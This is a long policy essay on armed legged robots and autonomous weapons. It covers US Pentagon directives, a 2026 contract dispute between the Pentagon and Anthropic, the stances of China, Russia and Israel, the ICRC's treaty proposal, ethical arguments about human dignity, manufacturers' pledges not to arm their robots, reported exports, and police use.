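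In a September memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told officials to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a change creates new risk. A robot dog with an anti-drone gun would presumably benefit. Faster approval is reasonable if the gun only ever fires at drones, which was not true of the US Army's 2024 turret. Two days after signing the memo, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

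Some evidence suggests that Pentagon projects do not always follow the department's softer guidelines. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 officials described their project's requirements as not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, some were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The staffing figures are more worrying, because the office that helps teach these principles had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February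 2026.

A law would be harder to change than a directive. A Senate draft of the annual defence bill would give legal force to some of the Directive's testing rules and forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't define those levels. The House draft was less specific, and according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it was uncertain whether the measures would become law. Horowitz is not especially worried about an update to the Directive, but he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law.

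### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, over whether a contract could rule out fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* (Fattahi, 2026) explains that the Pentagon's January strategy required AI suppliers to allow "all lawful purposes". According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the Pentagon pressed four leading AI companies to accept these terms. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

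The Pentagon and Anthropic seemed close on the weapons themselves. On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that Parnell still gave Anthropic until the next day to accept the broader wording. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying the most advanced AI was not reliable enough to power such weapons.

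On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Formal notice followed on 4 March. Rosen (2026), an Oxford specialist in technology policy, called this an unprecedented step against an American company. Anthropic sued, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

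Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted a supplier who would not "wig out in the middle", SecurityWeek reported. An army can't safely depend on software that a company might restrict during an operation, and many people would rather leave military policy to an elected government than to a company's executives. The June memorandum turned this concern into policy by requiring the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the troops rely on, or materially modify it without official knowledge and approval. A robot maker could presumably still build in a lock against autonomous fire if the government agreed to it in advance, but could not add one later on its own.

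The dispute concerned a general-purpose AI model rather than a robot's gunsight, and it did not change the Directive. But it showed that "all lawful purposes" rules out little. American law contains no general ban on autonomous weapons, so the phrase allows any that the Pentagon approves. The Pentagon said it didn't want weapons without human involvement, but it would not give a supplier a contractual right to hold it to that. It takes a similar position on a treaty.

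The Lieber Institute notes that a later agreement with OpenAI referred to the existing policy requirements for human control. If the contract allows that policy to change, the reference gives less protection than a separate prohibition. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, which is evaluating the CODiAQ, told a conference in 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in lethal operations.

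### Russia and Israel

Russia has told the UN group that existing humanitarian law is sufficient for autonomous weapons. It accepts that people should control these weapons but argues that each state should decide how. It regards "meaningful human control" as a political phrase with no basis in law, and has suggested that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators.

The argument against a universal standard has some merit, because a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs different supervision from a robot dog in a town, and a rule written for one might not suit the other. But if each state defines control for itself, other states cannot show that it has failed to exercise control. Under Russia's approach, for example, Russia could say that a soldier controlled a robot dog by switching it on, and there would be no agreed test to prove otherwise.

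Russia may also have deployed the kind of autonomous weapon it wants to keep the right to use. Just Security reports a Ukrainian intelligence claim that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an exploding drone that can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and CSIS found no such weapon in Ukraine.

Israel's position is closer to the American one. *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an older Congressional Research Service survey of national positions, lists Israel and Russia as opposed to a pre-emptive ban. Israeli delegates have argued that people exercise judgment at many points in a weapon's life, including when they program, test, approve and decide to use it. They also say autonomy could make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians. Israel also has a practical interest in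 the outcome, since its industry has sold the radar-hunting Harpy for decades.

Early decisions matter because an engineer who programs a robot to hold fire when it loses its signal may prevent more wrongful deaths than a tired operator would. Critics can answer that the engineer knows nothing about the person the robot will encounter years later. Early decisions work best for a weapon with a narrow task, such as attacking radars, and much less well for one that must judge people's behaviour.

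### China's narrow ban

China's delegation called in April 2018 for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. A few days earlier it had published a paper that defined these weapons by five characteristics. Lawfare criticised the definition as very narrow. The characteristics are:

1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
2. **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
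3. **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
4. **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

A robot wolf with a rifle is lethal, but going by Chinese state media's descriptions, it has none of the other four characteristics. A controller gives permission to fire, and the wolf is supposed to look for particular targets. No public account suggests that it expands its own abilities in the field.

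The wolf would not meet the definition just because it could fire without a controller's approval. If it hunted for armed people all evening and fired on its own, but its commander had a working stop button, it would still lack the third of the five required characteristics. A manufacturer could put almost any robot outside the ban by fitting an off switch, whether or not anyone was likely to press it in time. The case would be less clear if the signal were jammed, because the switch would still exist but couldn't stop the robot. An ordinary landmine would also fall outside the definition, because it doesn't learn.

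The fourth characteristic would limit the ban to indiscriminate weapons. The law of armed conflict already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between lawful targets and civilians, so the ban would mostly repeat an existing rule. The delegation also proposed banning only the use of these weapons, which would have left states free to develop and produce them.

China could reply that a narrow ban is easier to agree on, and that states can usefully ban a weapon before any army relies on it, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995. But working versions of those lasers already existed, so the ban stopped something armies might have used. Armies have no obvious military reason to build the kind of weapon China would ban, one that nobody can stop, that attacks regardless of its target and that develops in ways its owner doesn't expect.

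In a working paper, China (2022) kept the five characteristics but used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it said states should ban. It added a second class of "acceptable" weapons, which could be highly autonomous if people kept control of them and could suspend them at any time, and if they complied with humanitarian law. States would regulate these to make them "secure, reliable, manageable".

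This is an improvement because it would place some conditions on the robot wolf. A wolf that waits for permission to fire could qualify as acceptable. One that kept hunting for targets after losing its radio link would not, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. But it would count as unacceptable only if it also killed indiscriminately and learned new abilities on its own. The autonomous weapons that armies are most likely to want would fall into the wide gap between the paper's two classes.

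China (2025) kept to general principles in a paper on military AI for members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It said the technology should be "people centered", comply with international law and keep collateral casualties as low as possible. These principles do not specify whether a person must approve each shot when a soldier directs a pack of robot wolves.

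## The case for a binding treaty

Supporters of a treaty want binding rules that would also cover the autonomous weapons that fall between China's two classes. The ICRC has made the most detailed proposal. It has asked for new law since 2021 but does not want to outlaw every autonomous weapon. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that the ICRC's Laurent Gisel considered bans essential for only two categories.

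### Two bans and a set of limits

One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will hit. The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 compares using such a weapon to firing blind. The ban would probably cover weapons whose software keeps learning after activation. It would probably also cover some swarms, because robots that react to one another can behave in ways that did not appear when each was tested alone. Predictability depends on the circumstances as well as the design, so a robot dog that behaves predictably on an open range might fall under the ban in a smoke-filled building if its user could no longer tell what would trigger it.

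The other ban would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The wording the ICRC proposed to the UN group in August 2026 applies to any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase that echoes the definition of an anti-personnel mine. It also covers weapons whose target profile represents people in some other way. Without that addition, a manufacturer might argue that a robot that targeted rifles or uniforms was attacking objects rather than people.

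The main reason for this ban is that a person may be wounded or try to surrender after the commander has activated the weapon, which can change their legal status within seconds. The ICRC also cites the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. A commander who sends in robots that cannot recognise surrender or unconsciousness may break this rule without ordering a massacre, because the robots can be expected to keep shooting people who are already out of the fight.

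Autonomous weapons outside the two bans would remain legal within limits:

- They could attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.
- They could operate only in a limited area, for a limited time, and carry out a limited number of attacks.
- Armies could use them only where there were no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time. Otherwise it would need a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

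The words "by nature" exclude things that are military targets only some of the time. Unlike a tank, which has no civilian use, a civilian bus is a lawful target while it carries troops and stops being one when it goes back to ordinary passengers. A sensor that looks for the shape of a bus cannot detect that change.

These limits are close to current practice. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a human supervisor. The proposal would therefore rule out few weapons that armies already have and would mainly affect future ones. States have not accepted all of it. The July 2026 draft of the UN group's report contained no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, and it had dropped an earlier rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature.

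### What the campaigners would add

Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, and both want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with the Harvard clinic, differs from the ICRC mainly in relying on meaningful human control. It calls for a ban on weapons that operate without such control and would require it for all other autonomous weapons. The operator would have to understand the system and be able to intervene, and rules would limit where and for how long the system could operate and what types of target it could attack. In practice, much of this overlaps with the ICRC's limits.

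A larger difference is that Human Rights Watch also wants a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This duty would govern people's conduct, whatever weapon they use, so it could apply to a robot dog whose software suggests targets and whose operator accepts every one without looking. The ICRC's new rules would not apply to that robot, because a person approves each shot. The general duty would also cover police operations in peacetime.

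Stop Killer Robots also supports banning anti-personnel weapons because recognition software can be worse at judging some groups of people than others. Its statement to the UN group, *Box IV* (2026), argues that developers can reduce this bias but cannot eliminate it. A ban would at least prevent the bias from determining whom a weapon kills.

### Governments that want a treaty

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty. They include several with substantial armies or arms industries. In a joint paper, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) said on behalf of 42 treaty parties that they were ready to negotiate from the UN group's draft. The 42 included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Pakistan and Nigeria. They argued that an instrument would strengthen compliance with international law and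 keep people responsible and accountable for the use of force.

Argentina and 22 other states (2022), including Austria, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, stressed the central role of humans in the use of force. Brazil (2025) said it wants a legally binding instrument because autonomous weapons could have profound consequences for humanitarian law. In September 2026 Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, called for rules that preserve meaningful human control. The next month Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a new protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

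Supporters of a treaty don't necessarily support everything the ICRC wants in it. The 42 parties endorsed a "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts others, but in their paper they didn't call for a ban on weapons that target people. The seven states' proposal leaves the content of the rules to the negotiations. Governments also haven't yet agreed that the result should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the November conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument and left its legal status open.

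### The rules applied to four robots

The table shows how the ICRC's proposal would apply to four robots, assuming that users can understand and predict how each one behaves. Any autonomous robot that didn't meet this condition would fall under the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons.

| Robot | Who selects the target | Target | Result under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle dog fired by a person | Operator | People | Outside the new rules; existing law applies |
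| The same dog firing by itself | Software | People | Banned |
| Robot that shoots down drones by itself | Software | Objects | Legal within the limits |
| Robot that attacks tanks by itself | Software | Objects, with people inside | Legal within the limits |

If a person fires the weapon, the robot dog's software could probably still propose targets, because the ICRC treats tools that support human decisions as a separate subject.

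The proposed wording would make it unlawful to develop or use a robot dog that selects human targets by itself. The ban would apply even if the dog had a stop button, a low error rate or orders confining it to one street for half an hour. This is much stricter than the Pentagon's Directive, under which senior officials could approve such a robot, or China's ban, which doesn't cover a robot with a working stop button. The proposed wording covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so it seems to include a dog that has an autonomous mode for shooting at people, even if its operator never switches the mode on.

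Negotiators would have to settle which drones the drone-shooting robot may fire at automatically. A military attack drone is a weapon, and so a military objective by nature. But soldiers also fly small commercial quadcopters of the kind that journalists and rescue workers use, and these arguably become military objectives only through their use. A treaty that barred automatic fire at these quadcopters would rule it out against many of the drones from which soldiers most need protection. The robot would also have to ignore people, because it would fall under the anti-personnel ban if anything that moved could trigger its shotgun.

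The proposal would allow a tank-hunting robot to attack on its own, even though it could kill the tank's whole crew, usually three or four people, because the tank rather than a person triggers the attack. The landmine treaty makes the same distinction, banning mines that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines. The robot couldn't attack lorries on its own, since civilians drive them too, or tanks in streets where people still lived. It would therefore often need an operator in towns, where legs are most useful.

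None of these answers depends on whether the weapon has legs. A robot dog that hunts tanks with a rocket launcher could be legal, but a fixed gun that selects people as targets would not be.

### Checking a software setting

The two rifle dogs in the table may differ only in a software setting that a soldier could change after an inspector leaves. Testing may not solve this problem either. Stop Killer Robots told the UN group that simulations can indicate how simple weapons with fixed rules will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones.

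Supporters of a treaty mostly propose procedures. In its September statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch backed draft rules under which only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and the weapon's workings would have to be traceable. The ICRC says that states must already carry out a new legal review when a software change affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. These measures would help a government that wanted to comply, but they would be much less useful against one that cheated, because that government would conduct the review and hold the records itself. A treaty could also require a physical lock on firing, which inspectors could at least look for.

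Some weapons treaties work without inspectors. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and the landmine treaty relies mainly on states' own reports. But those weapons leave evidence, since people find mines in the ground and a blinding laser would leave blinded soldiers. A bullet wound looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

The objection is therefore serious, and a treaty probably could not stop an army from hiding an autonomous mode in a few robots. It would have a better chance of preventing widespread use, because an army that relied on autonomous fire would need to buy the software, train soldiers with it and write it into manuals, and somebody might reveal this. National rules are no easier to check from outside, since foreign governments cannot inspect a robot's settings to see whether the Pentagon is following its own Directive.

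### States that stay outside

The United States, Russia and Israel signalled before the November conference that they would oppose binding rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters there that some countries have the power and others have the majority, as quoted in Jovem Pan's *Países abrem caminho para acordo global sobre a regulamentação de armas autônomas*.

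If powerful countries stay out of the treaty, their robots could go on shooting at soldiers after jamming had cut the radio link, while members' robots would have to stop. In a tunnel or a stairwell, this could decide a fight. But the advantage is narrower than opponents suggest, because members could keep their remote-controlled robot dogs and their automatic defences against drones and missiles. They could also build machines that attack an enemy's armed robot dogs autonomously, at least in places without civilians, because such a robot is a weapon and therefore a military objective by nature.

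Past treaties give mixed evidence about whether a ban influences states that reject it. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, but over time it stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU. The ICRC acknowledges, however, that anti-personnel mines have not disappeared, partly because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their potential adversaries do. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left the treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined.

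The ICRC concludes that bans work best before armies have fielded a weapon, as with blinding lasers and the exploding bullets that states renounced in 1868. This is a good argument for acting quickly on robot dogs, since nobody is known to have deployed one that selects human targets by itself. It is less encouraging for autonomous weapons as a whole, since Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths linked to them in Ukraine, and the chance to ban autonomous drones early may already be passing.

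Stop Killer Robots wants willing states to negotiate a treaty even if others refuse. It points out that under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. The resulting treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or China, which have the best-known armed robot dogs, unless they joined. It could still bind countries that might otherwise buy such robots or make parts for them. That may not be reason enough for a state on Russia's border to join, and a treaty would need to offer it more, such as help with jamming-resistant links and defences against robots.

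### If the robot harmed fewer civilians

A ban on weapons that target people would apply even to a robot that made fewer mistakes than a soldier. No published test shows that an armed robot dog can do this, but a treaty might last for decades, and software could improve a great deal in that time.

The ban would do less harm than this suggests, because armies could still use remote-controlled dogs. A dog's software could warn the operator about a child behind the target, or block a shot at somebody with raised hands, because the ban covers only software that selects people to attack. The ban would lead to more civilian deaths only where the robot would do better alone than with an operator.

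That could happen when an enemy jams the link. If the robot has to stop, the commander may decide to destroy the whole building, killing people whom a good enough robot would have spared. The ICRC argues that the duty of precaution may oblige an army to choose a weapon that lets a person intervene, when feasible. That argument doesn't help when the only options are an autonomous robot and a bomb. This is the hardest case for supporters of the ban, although it depends on the robot judging people correctly inside a contested building with nobody checking.

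A robot that made fewer errors than soldiers overall might still make more errors about some people. It might, for example, be worse at recognising that a man with a crutch was unarmed. Stop Killer Robots' argument about bias is strongest in such cases. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, since soldiers are biased too and researchers can measure a program's errors more easily than a soldier's.

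In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn against basing the case for a ban on what machines get wrong. If the objection is that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, it no longer applies once they can. Rosert and Sauer would therefore base the case primarily on human dignity. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), this approach is attractive because objections about technology depend on assumptions about what machines can do, whereas some ethical objections would hold however good the machines became.

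### The dignity argument

The argument starts from the idea that every person has inherent worth. Anyone who decides to kill a person ought to take that worth into account, which requires understanding what a life is and what its loss means. A program lacks that understanding. It compares sensor readings with a profile and treats anyone who fits as a target. The wrong therefore lies in how the machine chooses its targets, and Human Rights Watch says it would remain even if the machine never hit the wrong person.

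Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022) makes this part of a broader complaint about reducing people to data and then using the data in ways that harm them. Human Rights Watch also quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who argued that a human being must decide to use lethal force and bear responsibility for each life lost. Compassion also matters, because a soldier who feels it may decline to fire even when the law allows it.

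Several philosophers and lawyers think this argument is inadequate. In *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), Lim objects that simply asserting a threat to dignity begs the question, so supporters need independent grounds for the claim. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, Ariadna Pop tested the argument against influential accounts of dignity and found that the resulting arguments either could not justify a ban or had implications that few people would accept.

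The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using autonomous weapons shows a lack of respect for enemy soldiers that using accepted weapons does not. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies that this difference is illusory. An artillery crew that shells a trench at night, for example, knows nothing about the individuals in it and does not weigh their lives one by one. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the crew at least decided to attack those people, in that place, at that moment. But a commander who orders a robot to shoot any armed man in a particular street has made a fairly similar decision, earlier and in more general terms.

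Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, observes that dignity arguments often claim moral rights for combatants that humanitarian law does not give them. The law allows an army to attack enemy soldiers who are asleep or retreating, and does not require anyone to feel compassion first. The appeal to compassion also depends on how soldiers actually behave. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, defends an earlier article which argued that critics measure machines against an idealised human soldier. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, fault Heller in turn for too much faith in technology. Human Rights Watch itself accepts that soldiers and police officers sometimes violate human rights egregiously.

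The tank-hunting robot kills a crew because their vehicle matches a profile, which seems no more respectful of them than matching their bodies. Anyone who wants a ban mainly to protect dignity should probably want to forbid that robot too, but the ICRC would allow it. Distinguishing between people and objects as targets is easier to defend on legal grounds, because a tank is much more likely than a person to remain a lawful target.

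The dignity argument reflects how many people feel about being killed by a machine, and governments may reasonably give weight to that. On its own, it seems too weak to justify forbidding a weapon that would clearly save civilian lives. But the legal risk is enough to support a ban without it, as long as nobody can show that a robot reliably spares people the law protects. States can revise a treaty if the evidence changes. In 1996, they tightened the rules on mines that they had agreed in 1980.

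## Robot makers and the spread of armed robots

Manufacturers can refuse to sell robots that will carry weapons without waiting for a treaty, which takes years to negotiate and binds only the states that join it. In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. Ghost Robotics, whose Vision 60 had appeared with a rifle a year earlier, did not sign.

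### What the six companies promised

In the open letter *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, ANYbotics and other robot makers pledged not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics, and not to support anyone else who did. They said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They also asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

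The companies give two reasons in the letter. Robots can now reach places where people live and work, so someone could use an armed one to threaten or hurt people there. Armed robots would also damage public trust in a technology the companies hope to sell widely. Boston Dynamics' chief executive, Robert Playter, was worried about individuals fitting weapons to commercial robots, according to Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022).

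The commercial motive arguably makes the promise more credible. A company that wants its robots in factories and homes has a business reason to keep the public from seeing them as weapons. It also knows the machines better than any regulator does, and it can refuse to repair an armed robot or sell its owner another. If most makers of cheap robots refused, arming one would at least become more expensive and less convenient.

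But the pledge has large gaps. The letter does not define "general-purpose", so a company could design a model for an army and argue that the pledge did not apply. The signatories also said they did not object to "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law, but it is unclear whether that covers a robot dog that an army arms later. The pledge has no auditor and no penalty, and it allows signatories to sell unarmed robots that find targets for soldiers to shoot.

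Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop* argued that a promise not to work with police or armies could have prevented more harm. Such a promise would also have stopped the companies from supplying bomb-disposal robots, which is a lot to give up to avoid misuse that might never occur.

### Ghost Robotics' answer

Jiren Parikh, then chief executive of Ghost Robotics, told the news site TechCrunch that the company would not dictate how government customers used its robots. But it sold them only to the United States and allied governments.

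Parikh also thought people were reacting to the robots' legs. In a 2021 IEEE Spectrum interview quoted by the journalist Atherton, Parikh called guided missiles "basically robots with weapons on them" and said nobody would have paid attention to a robot with tracks. Atherton partly agrees. A legged robot can follow people up stairs, which makes it frightening in a way a small tank is not, but walking, tracked and flying machines all raise the same questions about who controls the weapon.

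Ghost Robotics later set out a fuller position in *Robots in the Real World*. The company applauds the spirit of the open letter but objects that "general purpose" has no definition. It argues that in a democracy the elected government should set the policy, and points to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and the State Department's control over which countries can buy advanced American technology.

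This is a serious argument, because if a few companies can decide which lawful weapons an army may have, they are making defence policy, and voters cannot remove them. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's contract terms for much the same reason. But a company that declines to make a weapon does not stop the government from buying one elsewhere. The Directive is also a weaker safeguard than Ghost Robotics implies, since it does not require a person to approve each shot and does not bind the allied armies that buy the company's robots.

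The company's history is a reason to be cautious about any manufacturer's stated intentions. In March 2017 Parikh told Atherton that "we're not building these robots as warfare devices", although Parikh already saw a military market, especially in reconnaissance. Less than five years later, a Vision 60 carried a rifle at an arms show. Signatories of the 2022 letter could change their plans in the same way, and the letter has no mechanism to prevent this.

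Ghost Robotics and Boston Dynamics have since settled their lawsuits against each other. In a joint announcement, Boston Dynamics listed policy aims the two might pursue together, including a national robotics strategy and firm commitments to use robots in government. Although the companies disagree about weapons, they evidently want many of the same customers.

### Unitree robots in military hands

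The pledge is hardest to reconcile with the use of Unitree's robots. Ghost Robotics notes that videos have shown the Chinese army testing armed versions of them. Forbes BiH's *Kineski robotski psi naoružani su raketama i mijenjaju budućnost ratovanja* (2026) reports that Unitree's commercial quadrupeds began appearing in Chinese army exercises several years ago. Chinese state media have shown robot dogs with machine guns in building-clearance drills and drones lowering robot dogs onto roofs. The armed AS2-W seen in 2026 was also a Unitree model.

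Unitree says it is a civilian company and does not sell to the military. That could be true even if every armed robot in the videos is genuine, because the company sells thousands of quadrupeds a year and an army could get one from a reseller or a university. The US Marines' "robotic goat" also looked like a Chinese commercial robot, and there is no sign that Unitree helped the Marines. The videos are therefore good evidence that armies have armed this kind of robot, but they do little to show that Unitree knowingly sold to a military.

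But the pledge also included reviewing customers' plans and looking for technical safeguards. A company that took this seriously could respond to repeated sightings by tracing the robots and no longer supplying the resellers involved. Unitree does not seem to have announced any such step, and it may have little freedom to take one. Forbes BiH describes the military use of Unitree's robots as part of China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on civilian technology. A Chinese company that publicly cut off the Chinese army would take a much greater risk than an American company that turned down a Pentagon contract.

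The pledge has even less effect on companies that design robots as weapons from the start, and armies that can afford those robots do not need Unitree's. China North Industries Group began research on combat quadrupeds in 2020 and showed its first robot wolves in late 2022, according to Asia News Network. The six companies published their letter at about the same time. At an arms fair in Riyadh in 2026, a Chinese manufacturer offered foreign buyers the PF-070, a quadruped with four anti-tank missiles and a claimed range of two to four kilometres. According to Forbes BiH, the PF-070 is designed to keep a person in the loop. The Turkish company Roketsan had already marketed a missile-carrying robot dog called KOZ in 2025.

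### What sales terms, locks and export controls can prevent

Many people can now afford a robot dog. Boston Dynamics launched Spot at about $75,000 in 2020, more than 45 times the price of Unitree's $1,600 model. The cheapest quadrupeds are small and carry little, so they are of limited use to an army. They would still worry a police force, because a robot does not need military endurance or accuracy to frighten a crowd.

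Boston Dynamics relies partly on its contracts to prevent harmful uses of its robots. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the terms of sale prohibit customers from using the robots to harm people. Seitz, writing for the Daily Dot, quotes the company's promise not to sell to or partner with anyone who wants to use its robots as weapons. In February 2021 the art group MSCHF nevertheless put a paintball gun on a Spot robot it had obtained and let people control it over the internet. Boston Dynamics responded that the project misrepresented the robot, Gizmodo Australia reports.

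Terms of sale work best with customers who will need the seller again. An army that wants hundreds of robots will need spare parts and software updates for years, so it has a reason to keep its supplier. Someone who needs one robot briefly can ignore the contract. The terms may also be hard to enforce against a second-hand buyer or a foreign government.

On most known models the weapon is a separate module, so a software lock may be unable to distinguish it from any other load. The maker could also disable a robot remotely after learning of misuse, provided the robot still connects to the maker's servers. Armies have good reason to keep their equipment off those servers, since an enemy might find the remote off switch, and the American memorandum of June 2026 rules out such switches for military AI. Remote disabling is therefore most practical for civilian robots, where it could help against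 individuals who misuse them but keep them online.

Export controls are much easier to apply to complete weapons than to civilian robots that thousands of people can buy. A government can refuse a licence for an armed robot, its gunsight or its fire-control software, and these are harder to replace than the legs. Controls also depend on what the exporting government wants. Chinese state companies are promoting armed quadrupeds abroad, so China's government presumably sees some of these sales as an opportunity. If the United States tightened its export controls, some buyers could go to China or Turkey instead.

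### Reported transfers and use abroad

Serbia offers some of the clearest evidence that Chinese designs have spread. In September 2026, Chapple reported in *Serbia Reveals Armed Robot Dogs Days After Chinese Humanoid Factory Opening* that Chinese-designed quadrupeds had fired weapons during a Serbian military exercise. One exercise does not show how many of the robots Serbia has or whether ordinary units use them.

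The information on Armenia's robots is less complete. Armenpress' *New friend of our soldiers* reports that Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan posted a video of a four-legged robot responding to commands and called it "the new friend of our soldiers". On 28 May 2026 the army paraded four-legged "Wolf" robots through Yerevan. Massis Post's *Armenia Showcases New Weapons and Military Equipment for the First Time* (2026) describes them as reconnaissance-strike systems whose tasks include identifying targets and providing fire support. It does not name a manufacturer.

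Some Chinese news sites then reported that China had exported robot wolves to Armenia. Circumstantial evidence supports these reports. Armenia displayed several other Chinese weapons at the parade, and Nazaretyan (2026) explains in *May 28 Parade* that the army gives foreign equipment Armenian names, originally to keep purchases secret. The defence minister said that announcers had identified Armenian-made systems as such. However, Nazaretyan's detailed survey of the new equipment does not mention the robots, and Defence24's *Armenia seeks new military partners. Why is Yerevan turning to China?* does not include them in its list of Chinese weapons. It is well documented that Armenia has military quadrupeds, and they are probably Chinese, but a contract or a statement from either government would be much better evidence of their origin.

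The claim about Pakistan is more alarming and has much weaker support. Gulf Today's *Pak army adopts tech to minimise threats to soldiers* (2025), which relies on an unnamed source, reports that the army's new equipment includes a Chinese-made "Robo-Wolf" for identity checks, surveillance and combat, and calls it capable of "autonomous shooting". If that means choosing and shooting people without human approval, it would be the first armed robot dog publicly known to do so. But the phrase could mean only that the robot aims by itself. China North Industries Group says its robot wolves wait for permission to fire, and one phrase in this article is not enough to conclude that Pakistan's are different.

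Pakistani soldiers have at least trained alongside robot dogs. China Military's *China-Pakistan drill features Type 08 IFV with roof cage, grilles* (2026) reports that the robots took part in live drills during a joint exercise in Xinjiang in October 2026. This does not establish that Pakistan owns them or that they were armed. Binnie (2026), in *New unmanned systems seen in joint UAE, Azerbaijan exercise*, counted at least five quadrupeds supporting soldiers as they cleared buildings in an exercise that ended in February. This does not establish that either country owns the robots or that they were armed, as robots can help clear buildings by carrying only a camera.

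No armed group appears to have attacked anyone with a robot dog yet, but the spread of aerial drones gives some idea of what might happen. *The Evolution and Implications of Militant Drones’ Diffusion into Pakistan’s Threat Landscape* reports that Tehreek-e-Taliban Pakistan and the Baloch Liberation Army both announced drone units between 2025 and 2026. These groups have little reason to switch to robot dogs for now, because a small drone is faster, can fly over walls and is easier to replace. Robot dogs would be more attractive inside buildings or in places with good defences against drones. Companies and governments therefore still have time to make misuse harder, which they largely failed to do with drones.

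### Police forces

Police already use robot dogs, mostly to look into places that officers don't want to enter. New York's police department announced in 2023 that it was buying two Spots for $750,000. In March 2024 a gunman in Barnstable, Massachusetts, shot a Spot that the state police had sent into a house, and he might otherwise have shot an officer.

American police have also killed with a robot, although not a legged one. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas murdered five officers and then held out in a building. Police sent in a bomb-disposal robot with an explosive charge and detonated the charge beside him, a method they had improvised during the standoff.

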